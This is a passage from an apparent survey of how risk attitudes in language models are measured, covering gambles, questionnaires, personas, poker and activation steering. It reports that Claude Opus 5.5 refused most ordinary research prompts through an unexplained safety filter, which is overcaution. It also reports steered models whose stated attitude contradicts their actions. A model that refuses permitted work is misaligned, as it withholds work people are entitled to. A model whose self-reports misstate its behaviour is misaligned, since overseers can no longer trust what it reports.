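With even odds, u = 0.5 means risk neutrality and a lower value means risk aversion. In the pension scenario, the gamble returns either 2% or 12% a year, so a model that rates a sure 5% as equally good has u = (5 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.3.

A low u may come from the scenario, but some models also become more cautious when the numbers are larger or further apart. To separate these effects, Mikaelson and colleagues gave each model 16 dollar gambles with no story, combining four expected values from $4 to $200 with four degrees of spread. They used a regression on these gambles to predict the model's baseline u for a given size and spread, then subtracted that baseline from the u measured in the scenario. If the model in the pension example has a baseline of 0.45, the scenario effect is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15.

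Subtracting the baseline removes a constant difference between two models, like correcting for unequal intercepts. Comparing what remains still assumes metric invariance, because a scenario might change two models' attitudes equally but their answers unequally. It also assumes that models respond the same way whether amounts are in dollars or tokens. When the study repeated part of the grid in tokens, six of the eight models with a usable baseline gave consistent results. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to neutral with tokens than with dollars, so for those two the task partly measures their response to the unit.

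Most models were close to neutral in most scenarios. Only the pension scenario shifted GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro from their baselines. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios, giving up more than 20% of the expected value, and was more cautious than its baseline in nine. The largest effect was −0.44, in the autonomy scenario.

In that scenario, an AI system can either make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with even odds of 80 or 10, for an expected value of 45. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14. It calculated the expected value of 45 but didn't base its choice on it, writing that oversight catches errors it can't always detect itself. In another run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was offered a guaranteed 34, compared it with 45, and took the gamble.

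Scoring Opus 5's choice as risk aversion assumes that it considers more autonomy better, which it denies in its reply. An agent that doesn't want more autonomy could choose 14 even if the alternative were a certain 45. The item may measure a view about oversight in Opus 5 and a comparison of two numbers in Gemini. In a factor analysis, the item would then reflect different factors in the two models, and configural invariance would fail.

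### What the models' explanations show

If newer models differ from older ones because they have learned to calculate, then when older models depart from expected value, their explanations should contain wrong calculations or none. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this on an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using the vignettes and a token task with monetary stakes. Two judge models from other developers classified the explanations for all 13,538 choices of the lower-expected-value option and for a sample of the choices that followed expected value. The judges weren't told which model had written each explanation.

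The older models could usually do the arithmetic. Every model except GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in at least 93% of its departures. Miscalculation accounted for up to 11% of a model's departures in the GLM family and at most 5% for any other model.

Newer models relied more on the expected-value calculation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave the scenario more weight than the calculation more often than any of their successors did. When models followed expected value, the newer ones were also more likely to ignore the scenario in their explanations. In the GPT family, the share of these explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% to 93%. The evidence therefore supports a growing tendency to act on the calculation and counts against a new ability to perform it.

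This evidence depends on what the models wrote, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its choice. Some of their other results suggest that any firm rule can keep u stable when the prompt is reworded. In three scenarios where a low outcome has a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were risk-averse, yet rewording moved u by only 0.01 to 0.06. In three scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, rewording moved u by 0.15 to 0.24. A model that always avoids the closure is as predictable as one that always maximises expected value. Three scenarios of each kind are too few to be conclusive, but they show that stability alone doesn't identify the decision procedure.

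Calculation isn't a single procedure either. In 82 explanations, most of them about the pension fund, the model calculated something other than the simple expected value. The fund grows for ten years at either 12% or 2%, and different calculations give different certainty equivalents:

| What the model calculates | Equivalent sure return per year | u |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 7.0% | 0.50 |
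| Expected wealth after ten years | 8.0% | 0.60 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth after ten years | 6.9% | 0.49 |

The second row follows from expected wealth of (1.12¹⁰ + 1.02¹⁰)/2 = 2.16 times the original sum, the same as a sure 8.0% a year would produce. A model that correctly maximises expected wealth would therefore look risk-seeking on this item. It would score differently from a model that averages the returns, even though both ignore risk.

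### Even odds and equal expected values

The study used only gambles with even odds, as Mikaelson and colleagues note among its limitations. With even odds, the expected value is the midpoint between the two payoffs. A model that averages payoffs of 20 and 0 without considering the probabilities will therefore score the same as one that weights each payoff by its probability. A 20% chance of 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, would distinguish the two models, because the expected value is 4 but the midpoint is still 10. Gambles with even odds also provide little evidence about how a model treats rare disasters or jackpots, which people often overweight.

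Giving both lotteries in a question the same expected value reduces the role of calculation. Wang and colleagues built 10,000 such questions, with lotteries that differ in variance. Suppose one lottery pays 18 or 2 tokens with even odds and the other pays 13 or 7. Both are worth 10 on average, so a model that consistently chooses the second must be using something besides expected value.

A consistent choice between lotteries with equal expected values could still be a habit, such as picking the first option in a tie, so researchers have to vary the order. This design also shows only the direction of a preference. A model that always picks the narrower lottery might be willing to give up half of its expected payoff for safety, or it might use spread only to break ties. Measuring the strength of the preference requires lotteries with unequal expected values, but those choices also depend on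 calculation, so researchers need both kinds of question.

### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

Two models can score the same at one level of stakes and differently at another. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, with equal probability. The table shows the approximate share of the expected value that each model gave up for a guaranteed payment.

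| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | near 0% | near 0% |

At $10, GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Maverick both look risk-neutral. At $10 million, Llama is still neutral, but GPT-5.6 would accept about $9.2 million instead of the gamble. GPT-5.6 had been almost perfectly neutral and stable on the token ladder, so even a stable, neutral score there doesn't mean that it maximises expected value everywhere. Someone who tests a model with small sums before giving it a whole portfolio may find it more cautious than expected.

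The cause is unclear. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns from their training data, or that post-training made them more careful when a decision has larger consequences. In Holt and Laury's experiment, people became more cautious with larger sums mainly when the money was real. The models' choices shifted even though the money was hypothetical, but the sums covered a much wider range. The models may also treat an extra dollar as worth less at $10 million than at $10, in which case part of the shift reflects the value of money and not risk attitude.

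The two open models may have looked neutral because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked for reasoning. A prompt that supplies the calculation could easily make a model look neutral when it wouldn't have calculated by itself. On the bare gambles of the number-only baseline, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious between $4 and $200, and Qwen3-8B took the sure amount at every step of the widest gambles. Those gambles also differ from those in the stakes experiment in spread and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

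### Step-like and gradual choices

A certainty equivalent gives the point where a model switches to the sure amount, but not how sharply it switches. Suppose two models both have a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens. The first always gambles against a sure 9 and never against a sure 10. The second switches gradually, gambling 75% of the time against a sure 8 and 25% against a sure 11. Their scores are equal, but only the second model ever takes a sure 8. In item response theory terms, the models differ in discrimination. If such a difference persists between groups with the same attitudes, it is non-uniform DIF.

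Mikaelson and colleagues measure the sharpness of the switch to the sure option as the range of u over which the chance of choosing that option rises from 25% to 75%. This range is 2 ln 3 / |β|, where β is the slope of the fitted logistic curve, so a steeper curve has a narrower range. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually, as people usually do, in several of the 21 conditions. The other models rarely or never did.

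Agents with the same risk score can make very different choices. Ge and colleagues fitted a risk-preference parameter that is 1 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a risk-averse one. It was 0.87 both for GPT-5.1 and for 360 human participants. Yet GPT-5.1's choices followed expected value closely, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with it. The fitted models differed mainly in a separate decisiveness parameter, which was 1,000 for GPT-5.1's choices about gains and 96 for people's. Even the match in risk preference depends on the formula, because another version of the same model put the human parameter at 0.04.

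A gradual curve can also come from a mix of two sharp rules. Suppose a model chooses by expected value in half of its answers and accepts any sure amount of 7 tokens or more in the other half. Overall, it never accepts 5 or 6, accepts 7, 8 and 9 half the time, and always accepts 10 or more. A logistic fit would put its certainty equivalent at about 8, although neither rule has its cutoff there. The score would suggest moderate caution, but the model alternates between risk neutrality and strong caution.

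Completely uniform choices can also hide differences. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option along with its choice. In one task, a sure outcome and a risky one had the same expected value, and Jev chose the sure outcome in all 1,000 responses, whether the task described gains or losses. But the probability it gave the risky option was about 11 percentage points lower in the loss version. In another version of the task, describing the outcomes as losses raised that probability by 34 points. The choices alone would suggest that framing has little effect on Jev's answers.

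### Refusals as missing data

Mikaelson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 through the full set of conditions but left it out of their analysis because it often refused to answer. It refused 70% of the calls in the AI vignettes and 33% in the human vignettes. Even on gambles with no story, it refused up to a third of the calls in some conditions. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the same prompts.

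These refusals weren't random gaps, since in the autonomy scenario Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure option, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals in their introduction as a sign of more extreme risk aversion. Counting refusals as sure choices would make the model's measured caution depend on which option came first. The refusals also came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, so they may not reflect how the model would have chosen.

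Leaving out the refusals would cause a different problem. Suppose a model would gamble in 50 of 100 calls, and a filter blocks 40 of those 50 answers but none of the others. That would leave 50 sure choices and 10 gambles, so the model would seem to choose the sure option 83% of the time. We don't know whether Opus 5.5's refusals depend on the choice it would have made. With 89% of its answers missing, its true gambling rate could be anywhere from 0% to 89%, even if all the remaining answers were for the sure option.

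Quality checks can bias the results in a similar way. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded a condition when a model's choices reversed along the ladder, when its certainty equivalent fell at either end, or when it made an obviously bad choice. These are sensible signs that a model isn't doing the task, but a model that always takes the sure amount also lands at the end of the ladder, so the rule can remove the strongest cases of risk aversion. Only six of Qwen3-8B's 21 conditions were usable, and its average over those six was indistinguishable from risk neutrality.

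## Whether questionnaires, choices and realistic tasks measure one attitude

An investment firm that tests a model with token lotteries wants to know how it will manage a portfolio. The lottery score helps only if the same attitude to risk shapes both kinds of decision. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one construct convergent validity, and it is poor for risk attitude even in people.

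### Agreement between measures in people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitude or temperament, including six DOSPERT scores. Nine came from behavioural tasks, including lotteries and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. Most of the tasks paid real money. The other eight measures recorded how often people took actual risks, such as smoking or gambling. The table shows the average correlations, adjusted for age, sex and study centre.

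| | Self-reports | Behavioural tasks | Frequency of actual risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of actual risks | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.06 means that self-reports account for less than half a percent of the variation in scores on a behavioural task. The tasks also correlate very weakly with one another, so someone who keeps pumping the balloon in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task is only slightly more likely than others to choose risky lotteries.

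Some of this disagreement is measurement error. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.68 on average for self-reports and 0.46 for tasks. The standard correction for this unreliability raises the correlation between self-reports and tasks from 0.06 to 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap between self-reports and tasks.

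They also fitted a bifactor model with one general factor, R, and seven specific ones. Together the factors explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over the six months. But it came from the self-reports and frequency measures, and explained little or none of people's behaviour in the tasks. So people seem to have a general attitude to risk, but the usual laboratory tasks barely measure it.

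*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* later found a similar pattern when it combined 33 long-running surveys. Correlations averaged 0.41 among self-reports, 0.20 among behavioural tasks, and about 0.1 or less between self-reports and tasks. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so unreliability probably isn't the main reason the correlations are low.

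Self-reports of impulsivity, a trait related to risk attitude, correlate at about 0.5 with the judgements of people who know the person, while behavioural tasks correlate with those judgements at only about 0.1. Frey and colleagues cite this evidence against the objection that people's self-reports agree only because they share a bias. They suggest that self-reports agree because people answer from memories of real episodes. A language model has no history of driving or drinking to remember, so agreement between its questionnaire scores needs another explanation, and a response bias is an obvious candidate.

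### Separating perceived risk from the decision

Two models may decide differently because one sees more danger or because one accepts more of it. DOSPERT separates these with its two ratings. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, did the same for decisions, using six models and 100 people in three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the respondent sees | Perceived risk, from 0 to 100 | Decision |
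|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | A grid with walls and an unseen wind | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | Up-and-down moves compared with moves towards the goal |
| Triage | A patient's changing vital signs | Danger to the patient, rated when deciding | Urgency, from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent) |
| Investment | Recent prices of three assets | Market risk, rated when deciding | How much to put in the most volatile asset |

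Each model completed 100 trials of each task. Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and fitted an ordered logistic regression for each model in each task:

logit P(Y ≤ k | x) = θ_k − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Y is the category of the decision, and x is perceived risk divided by 100. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The four thresholds θ_k set how often the model chooses each category when it perceives no risk. The slope β, which Sun and colleagues call "risk sensitivity", sets how quickly the model's decisions change as perceived risk rises. β is negative if the model becomes more cautious as perceived risk rises.

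The fitted probabilities give an expected decision at every level of perceived risk:

E(x) = 1 × P(Y = 1 | x) + 2 × P(Y = 2 | x) + … + 5 × P(Y = 5 | x)

Sun and colleagues define a model's risk attitude as the area under this curve:

AUC = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Because x runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average expected decision over the whole range of perceived risk. It lies between 1 and 5, and a lower value means more caution.

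The area and the slope measure different things. Suppose model A has thresholds of −5, −3, −1 and 1 and a slope of −4, and model B has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a slope of 0:

| Perceived risk | Expected decision of A | Expected decision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Area under the curve | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If attitude is defined by area, A and B have the same attitude, even though B ignores danger. Blais and Weber define it by slope, which gives A and B different attitudes.

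### Six models in three tasks

Sun and colleagues ranked the models by area in each task, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6):

| Rank | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

The six models rank in the same order in the triage and investment tasks, so Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 1. In the drone task, Grok 4 moves from one end of the ranking to the other, which reverses its order with all five other models. The other 10 of the 15 pairs keep their order, so the drone task's correlation with each of the other tasks is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Without Grok 4, the order is the same in all three tasks.

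Kendall's W summarises agreement across all the tasks, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 for the five models, with a p-value of 0.017. The ranks of all six models give a W of 0.62 and, by the usual approximation, a p-value of about 0.10.

Chance is a poor explanation for the tasks' perfect agreement on the other five models, even though Grok 4 was excluded because of its ranks. If the three tasks had ranked all six models at random, the probability that removing one of them would leave the other five in the same order on every task is at most 6/14,400, or 0.04%. The exclusion matters more for generalising to other models, because one exception among six is compatible with anywhere from under 1% to 64% of all models being exceptions (a 95% interval that treats the six as a random sample). We therefore can't be confident that a seventh model's rank on triage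 will carry over to flying a drone.

The agreement among the five models could also come from response bias rather than attitude, because perceived risk is itself a rating. Suppose a model C flies, triages and invests exactly as A does but habitually reports 20 points more danger. At any given rating, C will look bolder than A, and its area will be about 3.4 instead of 3.0. If C had this habit in every task, its rank would be stable across them.

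The drone and triage tasks are also imperfect measures of risk attitude. In the drone task, wind pushes the drone along its row, so moving up or down doesn't counteract it, but the scoring counts these moves as cautious corrections. The model rates the danger after the flight, when it has seen its collisions, so the rating may partly reflect how well it flew. The triage task penalises missing a serious case more than raising a false alarm, so a model that only minimised its expected penalty would also look cautious.

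The slopes were less stable than the areas, and the order of the models by slope changed from task to task. By Blais and Weber's definition, the attitude therefore wasn't consistent across tasks. The slope differs from a loading, which describes how an answer changes with attitude rather than with perceived risk. But if a model's decisions change little with the danger it reports, they may also change little with its attitude, so unstable slopes are a reason to suspect unequal loadings. They also mean that two models' curves can cross, in which case the model that takes more risk in a calm market takes less in a turbulent one.

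Sun and colleagues also cite stable decisions within each task as support. When they repeated the same situations 30 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common category for a given level of perceived risk 99.7% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. Model B could reach 100% by always choosing category 3, so a high percentage shows only that a model is predictable.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that the models' attitudes span a narrower range than people's, but six respondents will usually span a narrower range than a hundred. The comparison assumes that people and models use the danger scale in the same way. Since they report rank correlations only for the models, we can't tell whether the people kept their order across tasks better or worse than the models did.

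### Fifty models and five methods

Ouyang and colleagues covered far more models. They asked each of their 50 models the following questions 100 times:

- whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- how willing it is to take risks, from 0 to 10
- how much of $10 it would bet on an asset that usually loses the stake but sometimes pays a large gain
- which of six gambles it prefers, from a sure $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70
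- how it would divide money between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond, on a scale from 0 to 10

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a model's answers to the first question, in which it labelled itself "risk-loving", "risk-neutral" or "risk-averse", predicted its answers to each of the others. Ten more "risk-loving" labels out of 100, in place of "risk-neutral" ones, were associated with a willingness rating 0.36 points higher. More "risk-loving" labels were also associated with larger bets, but "risk-averse" labels had no significant effect on bets. For the six gambles and the fund, only "risk-averse" labels had a significant effect. The researchers conclude that models' self-descriptions reliably carry over into their decisions, because the effects of "risk-loving" and "risk-averse" labels always differed significantly from each other, even where one of them didn't differ from "risk-neutral".

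This is evidence of some agreement, and it covers more models than any other study here, but a significant effect can still be weak. The test also relates every method to the same self-description, so it doesn't show how closely the bets agree with the choice of gamble or fund.

Some of the methods are ambiguous in ways that could hide agreement between them or create false agreement. The bet offers a 67% chance to lose the stake and a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet". If that amount is profit on top of the stake, the expected gain is 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 15.5 cents per dollar bet. If it is the total payout, the expected loss is 1 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 17.5 cents per dollar bet. A risk-neutral model would bet everything on the first reading and nothing on the second. The prompt for the six gambles lists them from safest to riskiest as options A to F, so a model that tends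 to choose early letters would look cautious.

Models also tended to keep their rank when Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the sums by 10 or 100. The original ranks explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new ones, depending on the task. But the questions were otherwise the same, and a model that habitually answers "C" or "5" will keep its rank whatever the sums.

Their training experiment is more informative, because it changed a model and then measured the effect with every method. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers:

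| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice of gamble (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Share in the index fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The model also began to describe itself as risk-averse every time. One change in training therefore moved self-reports and choices in the same direction, as we would expect if both depended on one attitude, though it might equally have changed several separate habits at once. When told to be risk-loving, the original model bet $8.16 and the trained model bet nothing. The trained model also bet nothing when told to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, so its answer on this task no longer responded to an instruction that should change it.

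### Poker

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models played Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on private cards before any shared cards appear. It measured how often each model chose to enter a hand at that stage and how often it raised. At tables with six copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between 18% and 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions.

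When each model played against one copy of each of the others instead, four of the six kept much the same profile. GPT-5.4 became more aggressive, and Gemini, already the most cautious, became even more cautious.

Rong and colleagues then raised the larger of the game's two forced bets in three steps, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by 4.75 percentage points per step. Gemini hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising than on entering hands. The gaps between models therefore depend on the stakes, much as the slopes in Sun and colleagues' study depend on the task.

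This shows stable styles of play in one game. It is less clear whether these styles reflect attitudes to risk, because the study didn't record how risky each model thought a hand was. A model that overestimates the strength of its cards will enter more hands than one that judges them correctly, even if both are equally willing to take risks.

The two sets of models come largely from the same developers, so their rankings can be roughly compared. OpenAI's model is the boldest in poker and in Sun and colleagues' triage and investment tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models in all three of their tasks, but in poker Claude Sonnet 4.6 was bolder than the models from the same three developers. Because the versions differ, this reversal may reflect a change in Claude's attitude rather than a difference between the tasks.

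### Changing a model from the inside

All of these studies compare a model's outputs, but Kocielnik and colleagues changed the internal state of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. To steer a model towards boldness, for example, researchers record its activations on prompts describing a bold person and on prompts describing a cautious one, then subtract the cautious average from the bold average to get a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the activations as the model runs should make the model bolder, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious.

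Steering allows a cleaner test than prompting because the researcher can apply exactly the same change while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game. If one attitude drives both, steering along a single direction should shift both the questionnaire answers and the choices in the game.

Kocielnik and colleagues built directions in nine ways. The self-reports were DOSPERT and a personality inventory scored for risk-taking. The behavioural tasks were the balloon game and a card game in which each card turned over earns points until a losing card appears. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table shows the median effects in these standard deviations.

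| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality inventory), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Directions built from either kind of trait description moved self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They moved behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, and applying them more strongly didn't help. Directions built from a model's own choices moved behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on self-reports. They kept only 7% of their effect on behaviour when the model played the other game, so they may encode something like "turn over many cards" rather than a willingness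 to take risks.

Instructions about the game moved both, so they seemed to be an exception. But only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of these directions that reflected surface cues, such as picking larger quantities.

They also combined a direction that moved behaviour with one that moved self-reports. When the two had opposite effects, the model reported one attitude and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of the combinations. A safety auditor relying on the questionnaire would have concluded that such a model had become more careful when it was taking more risks.

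These results are strong evidence against a single internal attitude in these four models, but one might exist in a form that none of the nine methods found. Larger models may be organised differently. The 7% is weaker evidence against a shared attitude than it seems, because people's behaviour in one risk task is also a poor predictor of their behaviour in another.

The results don't directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues either, since a pattern across models need not exist within any one model. Models from five developers could keep the same order in every situation because each developer aimed for its own level of caution in many situations separately. The ranks would then help people choose between existing models, but not predict what else changes when an update makes one of them more cautious about investing.

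### Agreement between instruments and invariance between groups

Convergent validity concerns several instruments in one group of respondents, whereas measurement invariance concerns one instrument in several groups. Either can hold without the other, as the following invented scores for six models show. Questionnaire scores range from 1 to 7, and the last column is the share of gambles each model accepts.

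| Model | Group | Questionnaire | Gambles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 3 | 30% |
| 2 | Small | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Small | 5 | 70% |
| 4 | Large | 4 | 30% |
| 5 | Large | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | Large | 6 | 70% |

Within each group, questionnaire scores perfectly predict how many gambles a model accepts. Across all six models the correlation is 0.85, far higher than the average of 0.06 that Frey and colleagues found between people's self-reports and their behaviour in tasks. But the large models score a point higher on the questionnaire and accept no more gambles. If the gambles measure attitude in the same way in both groups, the questionnaire has a higher intercept in large models, so scalar invariance fails. A researcher who saw only the correlation would trust the questionnaire and wrongly report that large models are more willing to take risks.

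A questionnaire could also have equal loadings and intercepts in two groups of models and still measure only how the models describe themselves. Comparing the groups' averages would then show a real difference in self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that this difference extends to what the models do.

Claiming that one model will take more risks than another with a client's money requires a test that is invariant, meaning it works the same way in both models, and whose scores predict investment decisions. Sun et al. and Ouyang et al. offer evidence on agreement between instruments, but neither study tests whether any of its instruments is invariant across models. For tasks that record perceived risk, the danger rating must also be invariant, because a model that habitually reports more danger will look bolder on every task that uses the rating.

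## What changes when a model is given a persona or a new system prompt

Comparability is also a problem when one model is given two personas. A bank might run a model with one system prompt for students and another for pensioners, then ask which version takes more risk. The two versions have identical parameters, but a prompt can change both the attitude the model expresses and how it uses a rating scale. Comparing the scores therefore requires measurement invariance across the prompts.

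### Three effects of a persona

A persona can change the model's risk attitude, how it uses the response scale, or what the items measure. Only the last two break measurement invariance, which allows groups to differ in attitude.

The following invented item means illustrate each effect. A model rates four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), first as an accountant and then as another character. The last two statements are reverse-keyed. In this example, a racing driver differs from the accountant only in attitude:

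| Item | Accountant | Racing driver |
|---|---|---|
| I would put my savings into a new business | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| I enjoy betting | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| I keep my savings in cash | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| I keep away from bets | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Every answer moves one point towards risk, so the average after reverse-scoring rises from 2.75 to 3.75. This is a real difference between the two characters.

A cheerful salesman has the accountant's attitude but agrees more readily with everything:

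| Item | Accountant | Salesman |
|---|---|---|
| I would put my savings into a new business | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| I enjoy betting | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| I keep my savings in cash | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| I keep away from bets | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The salesman and the racing driver give the same answers to the first two items, so a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, such as DOSPERT, would score them the same. Across all four items, the salesman averages 2.75, the same as the accountant. His intercepts are higher, so scalar invariance fails.

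For a professional poker player, the betting items describe a job. The next table adds a second version of each character, whom the prompt also tells to be slightly bolder:

| Item | Accountant | Bolder accountant | Poker player | Bolder poker player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would put my savings into a new business | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| I enjoy betting | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| I keep my savings in cash | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
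| I keep away from bets | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The poker player's average answer is 4.25 and the accountant's is 2.75, although the two treat their savings alike. When the characters are made bolder, all four of the accountant's answers change, but only the savings answers change for the poker player. The betting items have a loading of zero for the poker player, so they no longer measure that persona's risk attitude. We couldn't have learned this from one version of each character, because higher intercepts on the betting items alone would have produced the same means.

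Early work with personas used risk questionnaires to study stereotypes. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues had models answer risk scales as members of different social groups and interpreted each score as the model's stereotype of that group, which may be inaccurate. This interpretation also requires invariance. If a model plays one group as more inclined to agree with statements, a forward-keyed scale, where agreement always raises the risk score, will make the model appear to stereotype that group as reckless.

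### Prompts that contain the answer

The largest persona effects come from prompts that state the risk attitude outright. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab offers investors. Five questions measure risk tolerance and two measure time horizon, with higher time scores for longer horizons. Each model answered 100 times per persona. The table shows the average risk score, followed by the average time score.

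| The prompt describes | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | 24.7 / 16.9 | 20.0 / 18.0 | 19.7 / 17.7 |
| A risk-averse individual | 11.4 / 12.3 | 9.7 / 18.0 | 9.0 / 17.6 |
| A risk-neutral individual | 21.7 / 14.1 | 17.9 / 18.0 | 21.8 / 16.7 |
| A risk-seeking individual | 39.0 / 17.8 | 34.0 / 10.0 | 38.5 / 16.7 |

The risk scores rise by 24 to 30 points from the risk-averse persona to the risk-seeking one, and the three models largely agree. But one of the five questions asks how willing the investor is to take risks, and another offers outcomes from "low risk, low return" to "high risk, high return". A model can answer both by repeating the prompt. The models disagree on the two questions about time, which don't mention risk. As the persona becomes more risk-seeking, GPT-4o plans for a longer time, Gemini plans for a shorter time, and Llama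 hardly changes.

A prompt that describes a "cautious investor" can produce cautious answers to every question about caution without changing anything else the model does, which is the echo problem. The questions about time are only a rough check for it, because a bold investor could reasonably have a long or a short horizon.

For other personas in the study, some answers describe the investor's circumstances. Gemini's average risk score rose from 9.0 for a person with no investing experience to 26.0 for a professional. Two of the five questions cover the investor's knowledge and past investments, so a professional will score higher on them whatever their attitude to risk. Gemini's answer about acceptable outcomes did not change with the persona's experience, but its answers about willingness to take risks and reactions to losses did, so the persona affected more than the answers about experience.

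The choice of persona can also reverse which of two models scores higher. GPT-4o scored 5.8 points higher than Gemini when playing investors in their twenties, but 1.2 points lower when playing investors in their fifties. The models may link age to risk attitudes differently, or the questions may not measure risk attitudes the same way in each model. Cho and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because they compared averages and medians without testing invariance.

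### The same personas on three instruments

If a persona only makes a model repeat what its prompt says, the persona's effect should shrink as the questions move away from the prompt's wording. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 200 male and 200 female personas on three instruments. In the first, a model read a description of a person and labelled that person risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the second, it played the person and divided $10 between a stock index fund and a Treasury note, using figures for their past returns. In the third, it chose between gambles and sure amounts.

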